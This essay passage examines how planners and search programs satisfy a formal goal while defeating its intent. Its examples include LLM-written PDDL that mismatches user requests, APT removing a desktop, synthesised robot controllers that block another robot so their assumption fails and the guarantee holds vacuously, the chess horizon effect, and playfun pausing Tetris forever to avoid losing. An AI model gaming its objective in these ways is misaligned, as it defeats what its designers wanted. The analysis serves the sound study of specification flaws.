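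False alarms matter because designers may respond to them by adding restrictions that block useful plans or introduce real errors. Shrinah and Eder cite an earlier check of a model that had to schedule five data-producing activities with a buffer that held four blocks of data. The checker reported a schedule that ran both data-consuming activities first, while the buffer was empty. The buffer then filled, so the fifth data-producing activity never ran. The planner could not have returned that schedule, because its goal was to schedule all five.

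In another run on the cave model, Shrinah and Eder left the return to the surface out of the goal. The search found a sequence in which the diver prepares two tanks, swims in, takes the photograph and is stranded. They count this as a false alarm too, since the competition's goals always include the return. But for a user who asks only for a photograph and takes the return for granted, this plan is valid, and it is also the shortest because bringing the diver back takes extra actions.

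The argument that unused flaws are harmless therefore depends on the goal being right. Each check covers one model with one goal and one starting state. Shrinah and Eder accept that it must be repeated for every new goal, which they consider reasonable because planners also work on one goal at a time. But a planner using a model that passed with a complete goal can still strand the diver if the next user leaves out part of that goal.

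### When a language model writes the planning problem

Many users now describe a task in ordinary language and have a language model translate it for the planner, usually into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). PDDL splits a problem into a domain file, which defines the facts and actions, and a problem file, which lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. The planner's guarantee applies to these files, so if the translation is wrong, the planner returns a correct plan for a task other than the one the user described.

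In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) gave language models descriptions of simple tasks, such as stacking blocks, together with the domain file, and asked for the problem file. To mark the answers, they turned each problem into a graph of objects and facts, added everything the goal implied, and tested whether the graph had the same structure as that of the reference solution, so different wordings of the same problem were accepted. Of the problem files GPT-4o wrote, 94.4 per cent had a solution but only 24.8 per cent matched the request.

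Not every mismatch would have produced a bad plan. Zuo and colleagues found that the models often added object types that the domain did not use, apparently because they had seen other versions of the same textbook domains. Scores rose considerably when the marking ignored types. The result still shows that checking whether a planner can solve a problem gives almost no evidence that the problem is the one the user had in mind.

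*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tests stronger safeguards. Its procedure accepts a translation only if it obeys the domain's rules, the planner finds a plan, VAL confirms the plan, and the language model, called a second time, judges the translation faithful. The model gets up to three attempts, with feedback after each failure. On Planetarium tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, the procedure accepted 50 per cent of the translations, while 26.7 per cent matched the reference. With one worked example in the prompt, the figures were 58.3 and 41.7 per cent. Runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same general pattern.

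The gap was widest for problems with durations and quantities, where the procedure accepted 73.3 per cent of translations with a worked example but 6.7 per cent matched. The matching test was strict, and Rosa and colleagues caution that a mismatch doesn't prove a translation useless. But one recurring error was omitting the quantity that the planner should minimise or maximise. A planner can return a valid plan for such a file and still ignore what the user wanted to save.

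Using a language model to judge the translations was of limited help. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. The model had accepted three of the seven unfaithful translations and rejected eight of the seventeen faithful ones. The sample is small, but the results suggest that the model is not reliable enough to be the only judge.

Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, describe a system that writes both PDDL files from a description. They tested the resulting plans instead of the files, running each plan in a separate simulator that the system had not seen. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the system solved 95 of 106 problems and returned nine plans that failed. With Gemma 4 31B, it solved 65 and returned 31 failing plans, so about a third of the plans it returned were wrong. With Qwen 3.6 35B, it solved only 11 and returned 49 failing plans. They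 ran each setting once, so small differences may be due to chance.

A typical failure came from a task in which a robot arm sorts coloured rings on pegs. The description did not say that a ring under another can't move, and the generated rules often let it move. To catch such errors, Laule and colleagues had a language model compare the finished plan with the original description, without seeing the PDDL. When they removed this step, the number of failing plans from DeepSeek's version rose from 9 to 28. A sequence of moves is apparently easier for a capable model to judge than the rules that produced it, though Gemma often overlooked the same faults.

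Other errors appear only during execution. In *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (Gong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes and revises PDDL while exploring simulated houses. The planner detects syntax errors and unreachable goals, but if the generated rules let the robot walk through a closed door, only the simulator detects the problem. The system then resets the simulated house and tries again, which it could not do in a real house.

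All these tests measure whether the translation and plan match the stated task, so a plan that completed the task but damaged something the goal didn't mention would still count as a success.

### Installing a game and losing the desktop

The best-known accident outside research involves APT, a program that installs software on Debian, Ubuntu and related Linux systems. Few of its users would call it a planner, but software comes in packages that may need or conflict with other packages, so a request to install one becomes a set of constraints.

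Suppose there are four packages: a game *G*, a desktop *D*, and an old and a new version of a library, *O* and *N*. The desktop and the old library are installed, and the user asks for the game. The constraints are:

- *G*, because the user asked for it
- *G* → *N*, because the game needs the new library
- *D* → *O*, because the desktop needs the old one
- ¬(*N* ∧ *O*), because the two versions can't be installed together

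Only one of the sixteen possible combinations, {*G*, *N*}, satisfies all four constraints. The game requires the new library, which rules out the old one, and without the old library the desktop has to be removed. The user never asked to keep the desktop, probably because it did not occur to them that installing a game could put it at risk.

Linus Sebastian, who runs the YouTube channel Linus Tech Tips, showed a very similar case in a November 2021 video. He was trying to install the games platform Steam on Pop!_OS, a version of Linux from the computer maker System76. The graphical installer failed, so he typed the installation command into a terminal. APT listed the packages it would remove, including the desktop, and warned that he was about to do something potentially harmful. He had to type "Yes, do as I say!" to continue. He did, and APT removed the desktop, leaving him with a text-only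 screen.

The cause was a temporary mismatch between package versions. APT's resolver at the time used a heuristic that scored packages and settled conflicts one after another, without searching every combination. The incident therefore does not prove that removing the desktop was the only way to install Steam. In the four-package example, removing the desktop is the only way, so an exhaustive search would return the same answer.

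APT showed an exact list of changes and waited for explicit confirmation before making them, so everything a person needed to stop the mistake was on the screen. But Linux package names mean little to a newcomer. Sebastian had asked for something that millions of people do without trouble, so he judged the plan by what installing a program normally does. An experienced administrator would probably have stopped at the word "remove". Approving a readable plan protects people only if they know what the items on it are for and have some reason to suspect that this plan differs from the usual ones.

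The repairs relied less on the user's attention. System76 changed its version of APT so that typing the phrase was no longer enough to remove essential packages. Later that month, APT 2.3.12 stopped the resolver from trying to remove packages marked as essential or protected. In 2024 the APT developer Julian Andres Klode introduced a new solver, which became part of APT 3.0 in 2025. It backtracks when a choice leads to a dead end, so it can find solutions the old heuristic missed. Its first version also never offered to remove a package the user had installed deliberately.

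That last rule adds *D* to the constraints in the four-package example if the system has recorded the desktop as the user's own choice. No combination of packages then satisfies every constraint, so the solver reports a conflict. The user can't install the game without first explicitly removing the desktop.

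## A synthesised robot controller that blocks the other robot

The planners described so far assume that nothing changes unless they change it. A robot that shares a corridor with another robot can't plan that way, because the other robot's route isn't known in advance. Reactive synthesis handles such cases. The designer writes down assumptions *A* about how everything outside the robot (the "environment") will behave, and guarantees *G* that the robot must meet. A synthesis tool then either builds a controller that provably satisfies "*A* implies *G*" or reports that none exists. The controller is a finite-state machine, in effect a table that gives the robot's next move for each thing the environment might do.

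### How an assumption becomes a loophole

*Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015) describes a robot that has to patrol two rooms joined by a door. No controller could do this if the door could stay shut forever, so the designer assumes that it will always eventually open again. The designer also assumes that the door never opens while the robot is close to the inside of it. Each assumption is reasonable, but together they allow the robot to park next to the closed door and keep it closed. The first assumption is then false, and the robot no longer has to patrol.

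| *A*: the door keeps opening | *G*: the robot keeps patrolling | *A* → *G* |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The designer wants the top row, but the tool only has to avoid the row where *A* is true and *G* is false. A robot parked by the door avoids that row by making both false. This is vacuous satisfaction again, but the delivery van only had to stay in its depot, while this robot interferes with the other robot.

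Many synthesis tools use a restricted form of specification called Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). In temporal logic, □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", so □◇*a* means that *a* keeps happening, infinitely often. The core of a GR(1) specification is

(□◇*a*₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇*a*ₘ) → (□◇*g*₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇*g*ₙ)

In words, if each assumption holds infinitely often, then each guarantee does too. A full specification adds starting conditions and rules for single steps, such as a ban on collisions. The robot may not break its own step rules before the environment has broken one, so even a robot that blocks others will avoid colliding with them. GR(1) is attractive because synthesis is fast, taking time quadratic in the size of the game between robot and environment. Synthesis from unrestricted temporal logic takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

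### The maze

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives the clearest example. Two robots share a maze three cells wide and two cells high. The synthesis tool has to produce a controller for one of them, called "the robot" below. The other robot is part of the environment.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | the robot's corner | passage | the other robot's corner |
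| Lower row | the other robot's corner, where it starts | passage | the robot's corner, where it starts |

Walls separate the upper and lower cells on the left and right, so the middle column is the only passage between the rows. In each round the other robot moves first, by at most one cell and only into a free one. The robot sees this move and then makes its own under the same limits. *G* requires the robot to visit both of its corners infinitely often. That would be impossible if the other robot stood in the passage forever, so *A* states that the other robot visits both of its own corners infinitely often, which requires it to keep leaving the passage.

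A sensible controller exists. The robot waits in the lower right until the other robot has gone through the passage to the upper row. It then steps into the lower middle cell and waits again until the other robot reaches the upper right. Finally, it moves up and left to its own upper corner, and both robots later return in the same way.

Majumdar and colleagues gave the problem to slugs, a GR(1) synthesis tool, which produced a different strategy. The robot waits until the other robot has gone through to the upper row, as before, but then goes to the lower left corner and stays there forever. The other robot needs to reach that corner, so *A* is now false and the specification requires nothing more of the robot. If the other robot delays at the start, the robot instead moves into the passage and stays there, which cuts the other robot off from the upper right. In both cases, the robot never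 visits its own upper corner.

The maze existed only as a formal game, so the model had no outside world to misdescribe and could not contain a wrong entry like Dantzig's dry vinegar. The proof was also correct, since every run of this controller satisfies *A* → *G*. Taken separately, *A* and *G* each describe what the designers wanted from one of the robots. The only fault is in the implication that joins them. The kind of proof that some proposals for guaranteed safe AI rely on would certify this controller, because it only shows that the formula holds.

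### How common blocking is

Majumdar and colleagues write that such controllers are "regularly produced by synthesis tools such as slugs". Ehlers and colleagues say that synthesis algorithms frequently build them, and Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer say in *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* that synthesised systems tend to behave this way. All three papers propose remedies, but none counts cases across real projects, so these statements are opinions based on experience. However, the same fault has appeared in quite different problems.

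Ehlers and colleagues used slugs to synthesise a controller for a robot that patrols between two places on a 15-by-8 grid while avoiding a moving obstacle, which might be a person. When the two are next to each other, neither may step towards the other. The designers assumed that the obstacle would eventually move away if the two stayed side by side for a long time. When the obstacle is standing in a corner, the controller sends the robot to its goal only if the robot is already very close to it. Otherwise the robot may trap the obstacle there, so that it can't move away as assumed.

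*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a physical robot that did something similar. The engineers assumed that the forklift's station sensor reading would not change while the forklift stood still, and that the forklift would eventually leave a station if it drove forward. In some runs it drove forward, was still at the station one step later, and stopped for good. Standing still froze the sensor reading, so the assumption about leaving the station could never come true. To an observer, the robot seemed to have simply stopped, and the engineers wished for a tool that would find such cases automatically.

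Klein and Pnueli had already defined a suitable test in 2010. They call an environment *well-separated* if the system cannot force it to violate the assumptions made about it, and they gave a modified game that checks for this. Because the check works on the specification, a designer can look for the whole class of faults before any controller exists, which makes the loophole easier to foresee than Dantzig's bouillon cubes. In the maze, though, the check could only give a warning, because two robots that share a narrow passage can block each other, and any accurate description of the maze has to allow for that.

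### Why the algorithm cannot tell waiting from blocking

A GR(1) tool works out the set of positions from which the robot can win the game, meaning that it can make *A* → *G* true whatever the environment does. Take the simplest case, with one set of positions *F*_A that the environment must visit infinitely often and one set *F*_G that the robot must. Let *Q* be all positions, and let Pre(*S*) be the positions from which the robot can force the next position to lie in *S*. The winning set is then

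ν*Z*. μ*Y*. ν*X*. (*F*_G ∩ Pre(*Z*)) ∪ Pre(*Y*) ∪ ((*Q* \ *F*_A) ∩ Pre(*X*))

The program computes a μ fixed point by starting with an empty set and adding positions until nothing changes, and a ν fixed point by starting with every position and removing some until nothing changes. This formula nests three fixed points.

A position counts as winning if it satisfies any of the three terms joined by ∪. In the first, the robot is at its goal and can stay among winning positions. In the second, it can force its way closer to the goal. In the third, the environment has not yet met its assumption, and the robot can keep the game among positions where the assumption remains unmet. The third term is needed because a robot sometimes has to wait, for example while the other robot crosses the passage, but it also covers a robot sitting on the other robot's corner.

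The tool builds the controller from the order in which it adds positions to these sets. Majumdar and colleagues give a small game in which two positions receive the same rank in this order, although the robot can reach its goal from one and can only block the environment from the other. No method of extracting a controller from the ranks alone could distinguish the two positions.

### Requiring that the other robot still has a chance

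Several obvious repairs fail. If the specification requires *G* unconditionally, no controller can satisfy it, because the other robot might stand in the passage forever. Requiring both *A* and *G* fails for the same reason, since the robot can't make the other one move. A designer could add exceptions, such as allowing the door to stay closed while the robot stands beside it. Ehlers and colleagues object that such cases can be numerous and hard to find, and that listing them all would defeat the purpose of synthesis. Adding exceptions would also repeat Dantzig's experience with bran and molasses.

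Majumdar and colleagues keep *A* → *G* and add a requirement called *non-conflictingness*. At every moment, the environment must still have some way to continue that fulfils its assumptions. It doesn't have to take it. Let *L* be the set of infinite runs that the controller allows and *L*_A the set of runs in which the assumptions hold, and let pfx(*S*) be the set of all finite beginnings of runs in *S*. The requirement is

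pfx(*L*) = pfx(*L* ∩ *L*_A)

so that every beginning the controller allows can grow into a run that satisfies *A*.

Non-conflictingness can't be written as one more formula alongside *G*, because such a formula is true or false of a single run, and non-conflictingness depends on what else could have happened. A recording of the other robot sitting in its corner forever doesn't show whether the way out was open. In Majumdar and colleagues' example, a system goes round a loop of three positions forever, and the environment could at some point have left the loop for the position it needs. Deleting that exit traps the environment but leaves the run around the loop unchanged. Any condition on single runs that accepts the original system must therefore also accept the system without the exit. Logicians call requirements that depend on alternative runs branching-time properties.

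Majumdar and colleagues build it into the algorithm instead, with a fourth fixed point μ*W* nested inside the other three. The waiting term (*Q* \ *F*_A) ∩ Pre(*X*) becomes

(*Q* \ *F*_A) ∩ Pre∃(*W*) ∩ Pre(*W* ∪ (*X* \ *F*_A))

where Pre∃(*W*) contains the positions from which at least one move, by either side, leads into *W*. The set *W* grows outwards from positions that are at the goal or closer to it. A waiting position now counts only if some chain of moves leads out of the waiting. The algorithm numbers these positions by their distance from the way out, and the controller must always choose a move that lowers the number. Only the environment can raise it again. A robot that parks in a corner is not lowering the number, so the new controller can't include that behaviour.

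This alone does not protect an environment whose help the robot doesn't need. The robot might keep visiting its own goals forever while shutting the other robot out of a corner irrelevant to them. Majumdar and colleagues therefore check whether meeting *G* guarantees each assumption, and add any that it doesn't guarantee to the robot's own goals. In the maze, their algorithm returned the sensible controller.

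They compared the two algorithms on larger mazes of the same kind.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Three fixed points: states | Time | Four fixed points: states | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 | under 1 s | 46 | under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 | under 1 s | 1,401 | 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 | 21 s | 5,799 | 201 s |
| 25 × 2 | 94 | under 1 s | 2,144 | 4 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 | under 1 s | 14,259 | 32 s |

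Every controller from the standard algorithm blocked the other robot. The new algorithm was about ten times slower, although the worst-case time grows at the same rate for both. Majumdar and colleagues then made blocking impossible by letting the other robot move two cells at a time and jump over the controlled one. On the 3-by-20 maze, the standard algorithm then returned a controller with 3,926 states instead of 64. The blocking controllers needed few states because the robot made only a few moves before parking.

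Majumdar and colleagues point out that the new requirement also has a gap. It guarantees that the other robot has some way to reach its corners, but not that the robot can use it. Suppose the other robot has a battery that the algorithm was not told about, and after reaching the upper row it must go back to the lower left to recharge before it can visit the upper right. The robot is now waiting in the lower middle cell, in the other robot's way, and will stay there until the other robot reaches the upper right.

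### Other ways to ask for cooperation

Ehlers and colleagues had published a similar change to the GR(1) algorithm four years earlier. On a 32-by-32 maze, it raised the total time from about 28 seconds to 464. Bloem and colleagues rank fourteen levels of cooperation, from enforcing both *A* and *G* down to keeping *A* → *G* possible. Their method builds a controller that always reaches the highest level available. They illustrate the levels with an IT company that promises to repair or replace a customer's broken computer, provided that every traffic jam on the way eventually clears. The company would keep this contract if it blocked the road itself and did nothing, but it would reach a much higher level by leaving the road open and delivering new computers. The method accepts any temporal-logic formula, so it takes doubly exponential time, which Ehlers and colleagues consider too slow for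 robotics. *Obliging games* also require the system to leave the other side able to meet its assumptions, but the system must achieve its guarantees even when those assumptions fail, so fewer problems have a solution. *Assume-admissible synthesis* supposes that the environment never uses a strategy when another would do at least as well in every situation and better in some. Majumdar and colleagues regard this as a stronger assumption than theirs, which is only that the environment will meet its liveness assumptions unless the system prevents it.

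### Checking for vacuity

Hardware engineers had already encountered vacuous satisfaction when they ran model checkers on their designs. A typical formula for a chip is □(request → ◇grant), which requires that every request eventually receives a grant. If no request can occur, the formula holds even in a design that never grants anything. In 1997 Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported that typically 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, such a pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the description of the environment.

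A vacuity check looks for a part of the formula that makes no difference. Beer and colleagues call a formula vacuous in a design if some part of it can be replaced with any other formula without affecting whether it holds. For the chip, a checker can replace "grant" with "false". The formula then requires that no request ever occurs, and if it still passes, the original pass gave no information about grants. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe the idea more generally as a search for properties that would still hold if made stronger.

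A vacuous pass can be harmless. For example, an engineer may write a rule for handling an error that the finished design prevents. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, notes that studies found vacuous passes that the people doing the verification did not consider a problem. Since some definitions of vacuity are slow to check, users may wait a long time for results that don't interest them.

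A vacuity check would catch the maze controller. In every run the other robot either loses access to a corner or never completes its own round, so *A* is always false and *A* → *G* is true whatever *G* is. The forklift controller would probably pass the check, because the forklift stopped only in some runs, and one run in which *A* holds is enough to make *A* → *G* non-vacuous for the controller as a whole. Non-conflictingness is stricter because it must hold at every point of every run.

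### Better assumptions, and how to repair them

The alternative is to write assumptions that a controller cannot falsify. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) gives a minimal example of what to avoid. If the assumption is that the signal "out" will eventually go high, but the system controls "out", the system can keep it low forever and ignore the rest of the specification.

*Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (Anand, Mallik and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for computing assumptions automatically and requires each assumption to have three properties. It must be *sufficient*, meaning the system can win whenever winning is possible with the environment's help. It must be *implementable*, meaning the environment can fulfil it whatever the system does. It must also be *permissive*, meaning it excludes no run in which the system's goal is met.

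The assumption in the maze is not implementable, since the robot can sit on the other robot's corner. A replacement could use one of Anand and colleagues' building blocks, the assumption that if the environment has the opportunity to make certain moves infinitely often, it makes at least one of them infinitely often. For the maze, part of the new assumption might be that if the other robot is next to its corner infinitely often while the corner is free, it enters the corner infinitely often. If the robot occupies the corner, the other robot has no opportunity to enter, but the new assumption remains true, so the robot still has to visit its own corners.

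Assumptions can also fail because the designer was wrong about the world. Recent work tries to repair the specification when this happens. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) allows the repair process to change assumptions about the effects of the robot's own skills, but not those it classes as "hard" assumptions.

Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, describe an arbiter that decides which of two devices may use a shared connection on a chip. It must eventually grant each request, never serve both devices at once, and grant nothing while it is switched off. The designer assumed that the arbiter would always be switched on, but it was later switched off. They define a valid repair as a specification that allows the observed behaviour, assumes less than the original, guarantees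 nothing beyond it, and still has a controller. They note that a specification with "true" for every assumption and every guarantee meets this definition, although it requires nothing. The definition was therefore open to gaming, and they added rules for preferring one repair to another, such as choosing the stronger guarantees when the assumptions are the same. In their five case studies, they found repairs that kept all the original guarantees.

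An earlier repair method had dropped both the failed assumption and the rule against granting access while switched off. Georgescu and colleagues offer two alternatives that keep every guarantee. The first assumes only that the arbiter keeps being switched on again, which the arbiter can't falsify because it has no influence over its switch. The second assumes that the arbiter is never off while a device has access. Read as a plain implication, the second has the same loophole as the maze. If the arbiter stays off forever while a device keeps requesting access, granting nothing keeps the assumption true but violates the guarantee that requests are answered. In that case, the arbiter can satisfy *A* → *G* only by granting access while switched off, which breaks a guarantee but also makes the assumption false.

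*Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026), from the same month, addresses this kind of fault in robots that run ROS 2, a widely used robot software framework. It adds checks for controllers that prevent the environment from meeting the assumptions made about it, and carries these checks through each stage from the specification to the program that runs on the robot.

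## Game-tree search that delays a loss instead of avoiding it

A GR(1) tool solves its game by working out every position from which the robot can win. Chess has far too many positions for that, so a chess program follows sequences of moves up to a fixed length and estimates how good the positions it reaches are.

Programmers measure this length in half-moves, each a single move by one player. The estimate comes from an evaluation function, which in early programs was a formula written by hand. A simple one gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, then subtracts the opponent's total from the program's. Let *e*(*s*) be this estimate for position *s*, and let *V*(*s*, *d*) be the value of *s* after a search of *d* half-moves. Then *V*(*s*, 0) = *e*(*s*). For larger *d*, if it is the program's turn, *V*(*s*, *d*) is the highest *V*(*t*, *d* − 1) among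 the positions *t* that can be reached from *s* in one move. If it is the opponent's turn, *V*(*s*, *d*) is the lowest. This procedure is called minimax because the opponent minimises the value that the program maximises.

### A capture just past the last move examined

Suppose the program plays White, the material is level, and the search covers three half-moves. White's queen has no escape, and Black can capture it next move without losing any material in return. White can also give check with a bishop, and Black's only legal reply is to capture the bishop.

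| White's first move | Black's reply | White's next move | Score where the search stops | Black's next move | True result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | takes the queen | quiet move | −9 | quiet move | −9 |
| Bishop check | takes the bishop | quiet move | −3 | takes the queen | −12 |

The program gives the check because −3 is better than −9. White then loses the queen anyway, for a total loss of 12 points instead of 9. The error comes entirely from where the search stops, since the evaluation function counts the pieces correctly and the programmer does want to keep them.

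Hans Berliner called this the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). In his doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), he wrote that anything the evaluation function can't detect at the end of a line "does not exist as far as the program is concerned".

Searching deeper eventually fixes the fault in the example, but a small increase in depth may not be enough. Each sacrifice of this kind delays the queen's capture by two half-moves, so a program with several pieces to sacrifice can push the capture past the end of a longer search.

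| Search depth (half-moves) | Pieces needed to hide the capture | Score of that line | Score of losing only the queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −3 | −9 |
| 5 | 2 | −6 | −9 |
| 7 | 3 | −9 | −9 |
| 9 | 4 | −12 | −9 |

At a depth of five half-moves, the program still throws pieces away to delay the capture. At nine, the delays would lose more material than the queen is worth, so the program lets the queen be captured. More generally, if each delay loses *c* points and the doomed piece is worth *q*, the search has to be deeper than 2*q*/*c* + 1 half-moves. If White can delay the capture with pawns instead of bishops, the search has to be deeper than 19 half-moves. The best programs of Berliner's time searched about five, and if a program considers ten moves in every position, each extra half-move multiplies the number of positions to search by ten.

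### Quiescence search and selective deepening

A fix that takes less computation is to stop only in quiet positions. When the regular search reaches its limit, a quiescence search continues, considering only captures, until neither side gains by making another. In the example, it would include Black's capture of the queen and correct the score of the bishop check to −12. Chess programs already used quiescence search in the early 1970s, and Berliner's best-known example is a position where it fails.

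White's bishop is on a4, and Black's pawns are about to win it. A search three half-moves deep first tries retreating the bishop to b3, but Black advances a pawn to trap it there, and the quiescence search finds the capture that follows. The program then finds a line that looks better, in which White pushes a central pawn to attack a knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, so Black does better to take the pawn. White then retreats the bishop to b3, and the regular search ends. Black has no capture that wins the bishop in this position, so the program scores it as if White had saved the bishop and lost only a pawn.

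Black can still trap the bishop on the next move by advancing a pawn. The program misses this because the advance is not a capture, so the quiescence search ignores it. Berliner expected the program to give up a rook for a bishop next, to gain another delay. He had watched programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

Richard Greenblatt's chess program of 1967 had a partial remedy. Whenever it found a new best line, it searched that line two half-moves further to check whether the advantage lasted. The extra search catches the pawn advance in Berliner's example, but not a threat that takes two moves to carry out. Berliner concluded that shifting the horizon was not enough.

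He preferred selective deepening, which follows a few important lines a long way and drops the rest. His program CAPS-II used the same rules throughout the search, so it never reached a depth past which it considered only captures. It regularly searched ten half-moves deep by considering only about 1.5 to 3 moves per position. It solved some long combinations but missed others that a short search of every move would have found. According to *Computer Chess and Search*, another program, Cray Blitz, also discarded some moves in every position at first, but the time saved was often not worth the risk of missing a good move, and its developers stopped doing this once they had a faster computer.

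Berliner also described a positive horizon effect, in which a program takes a small gain now and forfeits a larger one later. In one of his positions, White has a pawn close to promotion. A search three half-moves deep finds that pushing the pawn at once forces Black to give up a knight for it. White is then ahead, but has to force checkmate with only a bishop and a knight, which is difficult. Making two bishop moves first would have secured a new queen, but that gain was beyond the search depth, so it didn't count toward the score.

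Another of his positions, an endgame, shows a different fault. The evaluation function gives points for a king near the centre of the board, so the program moves its king there, then has to move it away again because it has nothing better to do. The winning plan is to walk the king round the side of the board to attack undefended pawns. Central squares are often good for a king, but here moving to one gains points without bringing the program any closer to winning.

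### Two programs that play Nintendo games

A score that a program infers from examples can also fail to match the goal. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes two programs for playing games on the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console. The paper appeared on 1 April at SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer science conference, but the programs are real. Learnfun infers a measure of winning from a recording of a person playing, and playfun searches for button presses that increase that measure.

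The console has only 2,048 bytes of main memory, and games usually keep values such as the score or the level at fixed addresses. Learnfun is based on the assumption that winning makes some of these values go up. But the level number falls from 4 to 1 when Mario advances from World 1-4 to World 2-1, so Learnfun can't treat each byte separately. Instead, it searches for ordered lists of addresses ⟨*L*₁, …, *L*ₖ⟩ and compares two snapshots of memory at the first address where they differ, much as words are put in alphabetical order. With the world first and the level second, 2-1 ranks above 1-4.

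To build such an ordering, learnfun takes a set of snapshots from the recording and keeps adding addresses as long as the ordering never goes down from one snapshot to the next. It produces many orderings from different parts of the recording and gives each a weight. Let *F*(*M*) be the rank of snapshot *M*'s value among all the values the ordering took in the recording, scaled between 0 and 1. The weight is *F*(last snapshot) − *F*(first snapshot), or zero if that is negative.

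Playfun runs the game in an emulator, a program that imitates the console and can save and restore its exact state. It keeps 40 possible futures, sequences of button presses lasting 50 to 800 frames, or up to about 13 seconds. Most are made of ten-frame snippets from the human recording. To choose the next ten frames of input, playfun tries the openings of these futures, runs all the futures from the end of each opening, and plays the opening whose continuations raise the weighted orderings most. It then replaces the worst futures with random ones or altered copies of the best. Playfun searches only for the next buttons to press, unlike the evolutionary searches that evolve a game player over many generations.

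Murphy used the same settings for every game. The explanations below are mostly his guesses.

| Game | What playfun did | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | Finished the first two levels, then repeatedly jumped into pits in the third | The objective left out lives, and a death cost little progress |
| Pac-Man | Died on the first level with 13 dots left | None of its futures came near a dot |
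| The Karate Kid | Reached the last round of the opening tournament and lost | The orderings could not reward a fall in the opponent's health |
| Bubble Bobble | Finished more levels than the human recording, with long pauses | Pausing gave it time to find a better future |
| Tetris | Cleared no lines, then paused just before losing | Each placed piece earned points, and pausing avoided the loss |

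In Super Mario Bros., playfun exploited a bug that lets Mario stomp on an enemy whenever he is moving downwards, even if the enemy is above him. This delighted Murphy, who had hoped for novel play.

In Tetris, a player arranges falling pieces into complete rows, which then disappear, and loses when the pile reaches the top. Playfun stacked the pieces worse than random placement would have. When the next piece was about to end the game, Playfun paused the game and left it paused.

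The way learnfun assigns weights probably explains why pausing scored best. An ordering gets the highest weight if it starts at its lowest value and ends at its highest. A timer that never resets does this however well the person plays, and Murphy found orderings for Tetris that appeared to track frame counters. He suggested that in Bubble Bobble a paused game still looked like modest progress because numbers such as the position in the music kept rising. If the same was true of Tetris, pausing kept adding a little to the score. When playfun paused, the pile was so high that continued play probably led to a loss within the 13 seconds it could search. Playfun could pause because Murphy had pressed the pause button to get through the menus in his recording.

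The search depth also helps to explain how playfun got into this position. Early in the game, the loss lay far beyond the longest future it searched, so bad stacking carried no penalty. Murphy noticed slightly more sensible play as the screen filled, probably because some futures now included the end of the game. A longer search might therefore have stacked the pieces better, but it would still have ranked pausing above any line that led to a loss. A deeper search finds that the queen is still captured after the bishop sacrifice, but no search depth is enough to find a loss in a game that stays paused, because that game never ends.

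Nobody wrote this objective by hand, so the case is weaker evidence about hand-written objectives than Dantzig's formula for fullness. A person can still read the objective. Murphy prints one of the orderings for Super Mario Bros., a list of 43 memory addresses, and comments that its smoothest stretches are probably timers. But a reader has to find out what each address stores to understand the list. Murphy didn't check whether the score appeared in his orderings because he wanted to avoid tailoring the method to one game.

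### When more search helps

Searching deeper helps chess programs because the rules define the goal. A search that followed every line to checkmate or a draw would not need the evaluation function, so it would have no horizon effect and would not overvalue central squares. Playfun can also search further, but it has no such final result to check, so it still scores the last position with the same orderings.

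Murphy's experience with the second level of Super Mario Bros. is a rough test of the difference. Near the start, a ledge with four coins leads to a dead end. In most early versions of playfun, Mario jumped up for the coins and then kept jumping against a wall until time ran out. Murphy spent about six weekends and thousands of hours of computer time on the level. He added a routine that tried variations on earlier play and kept any that scored better, but Mario still got stuck.

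While writing the paper, Murphy noticed a bug in learnfun that gave too much weight to orderings that started high. After he fixed it, Mario collected the coins, jumped back down almost immediately and finished the level. Murphy concluded that the orderings and their weights needed more work, and that a simpler search might be enough. The comparison covers only one obstacle in one game, but it is fairly informative because the objective changed while the search routine stayed much the same.

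Murphy found that playfun always seemed to play better when it searched more futures. The orderings mostly rose when Mario made progress, so finding better ways to raise them usually helped him. But the Tetris pause also depended on searching ahead. A program that examined only the next frame would have had no reason to pause just before the last piece, and would have lost. This fits Krakovna and colleagues' point that a better algorithm can end up further from what the designer wanted.

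### Complete search with a different measure of distance

Search depth doesn't matter for positions in an endgame tablebase, which lists every position with a small number of pieces and the exact result of perfect play from each. The program that builds it starts with all the checkmates and works backwards, first to positions where one side can give checkmate in one move, then to positions that lead to those, and so on. In 2018, revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* that the free Syzygy collection covered all positions with up to seven pieces. There are about 424 trillion positions with exactly seven.

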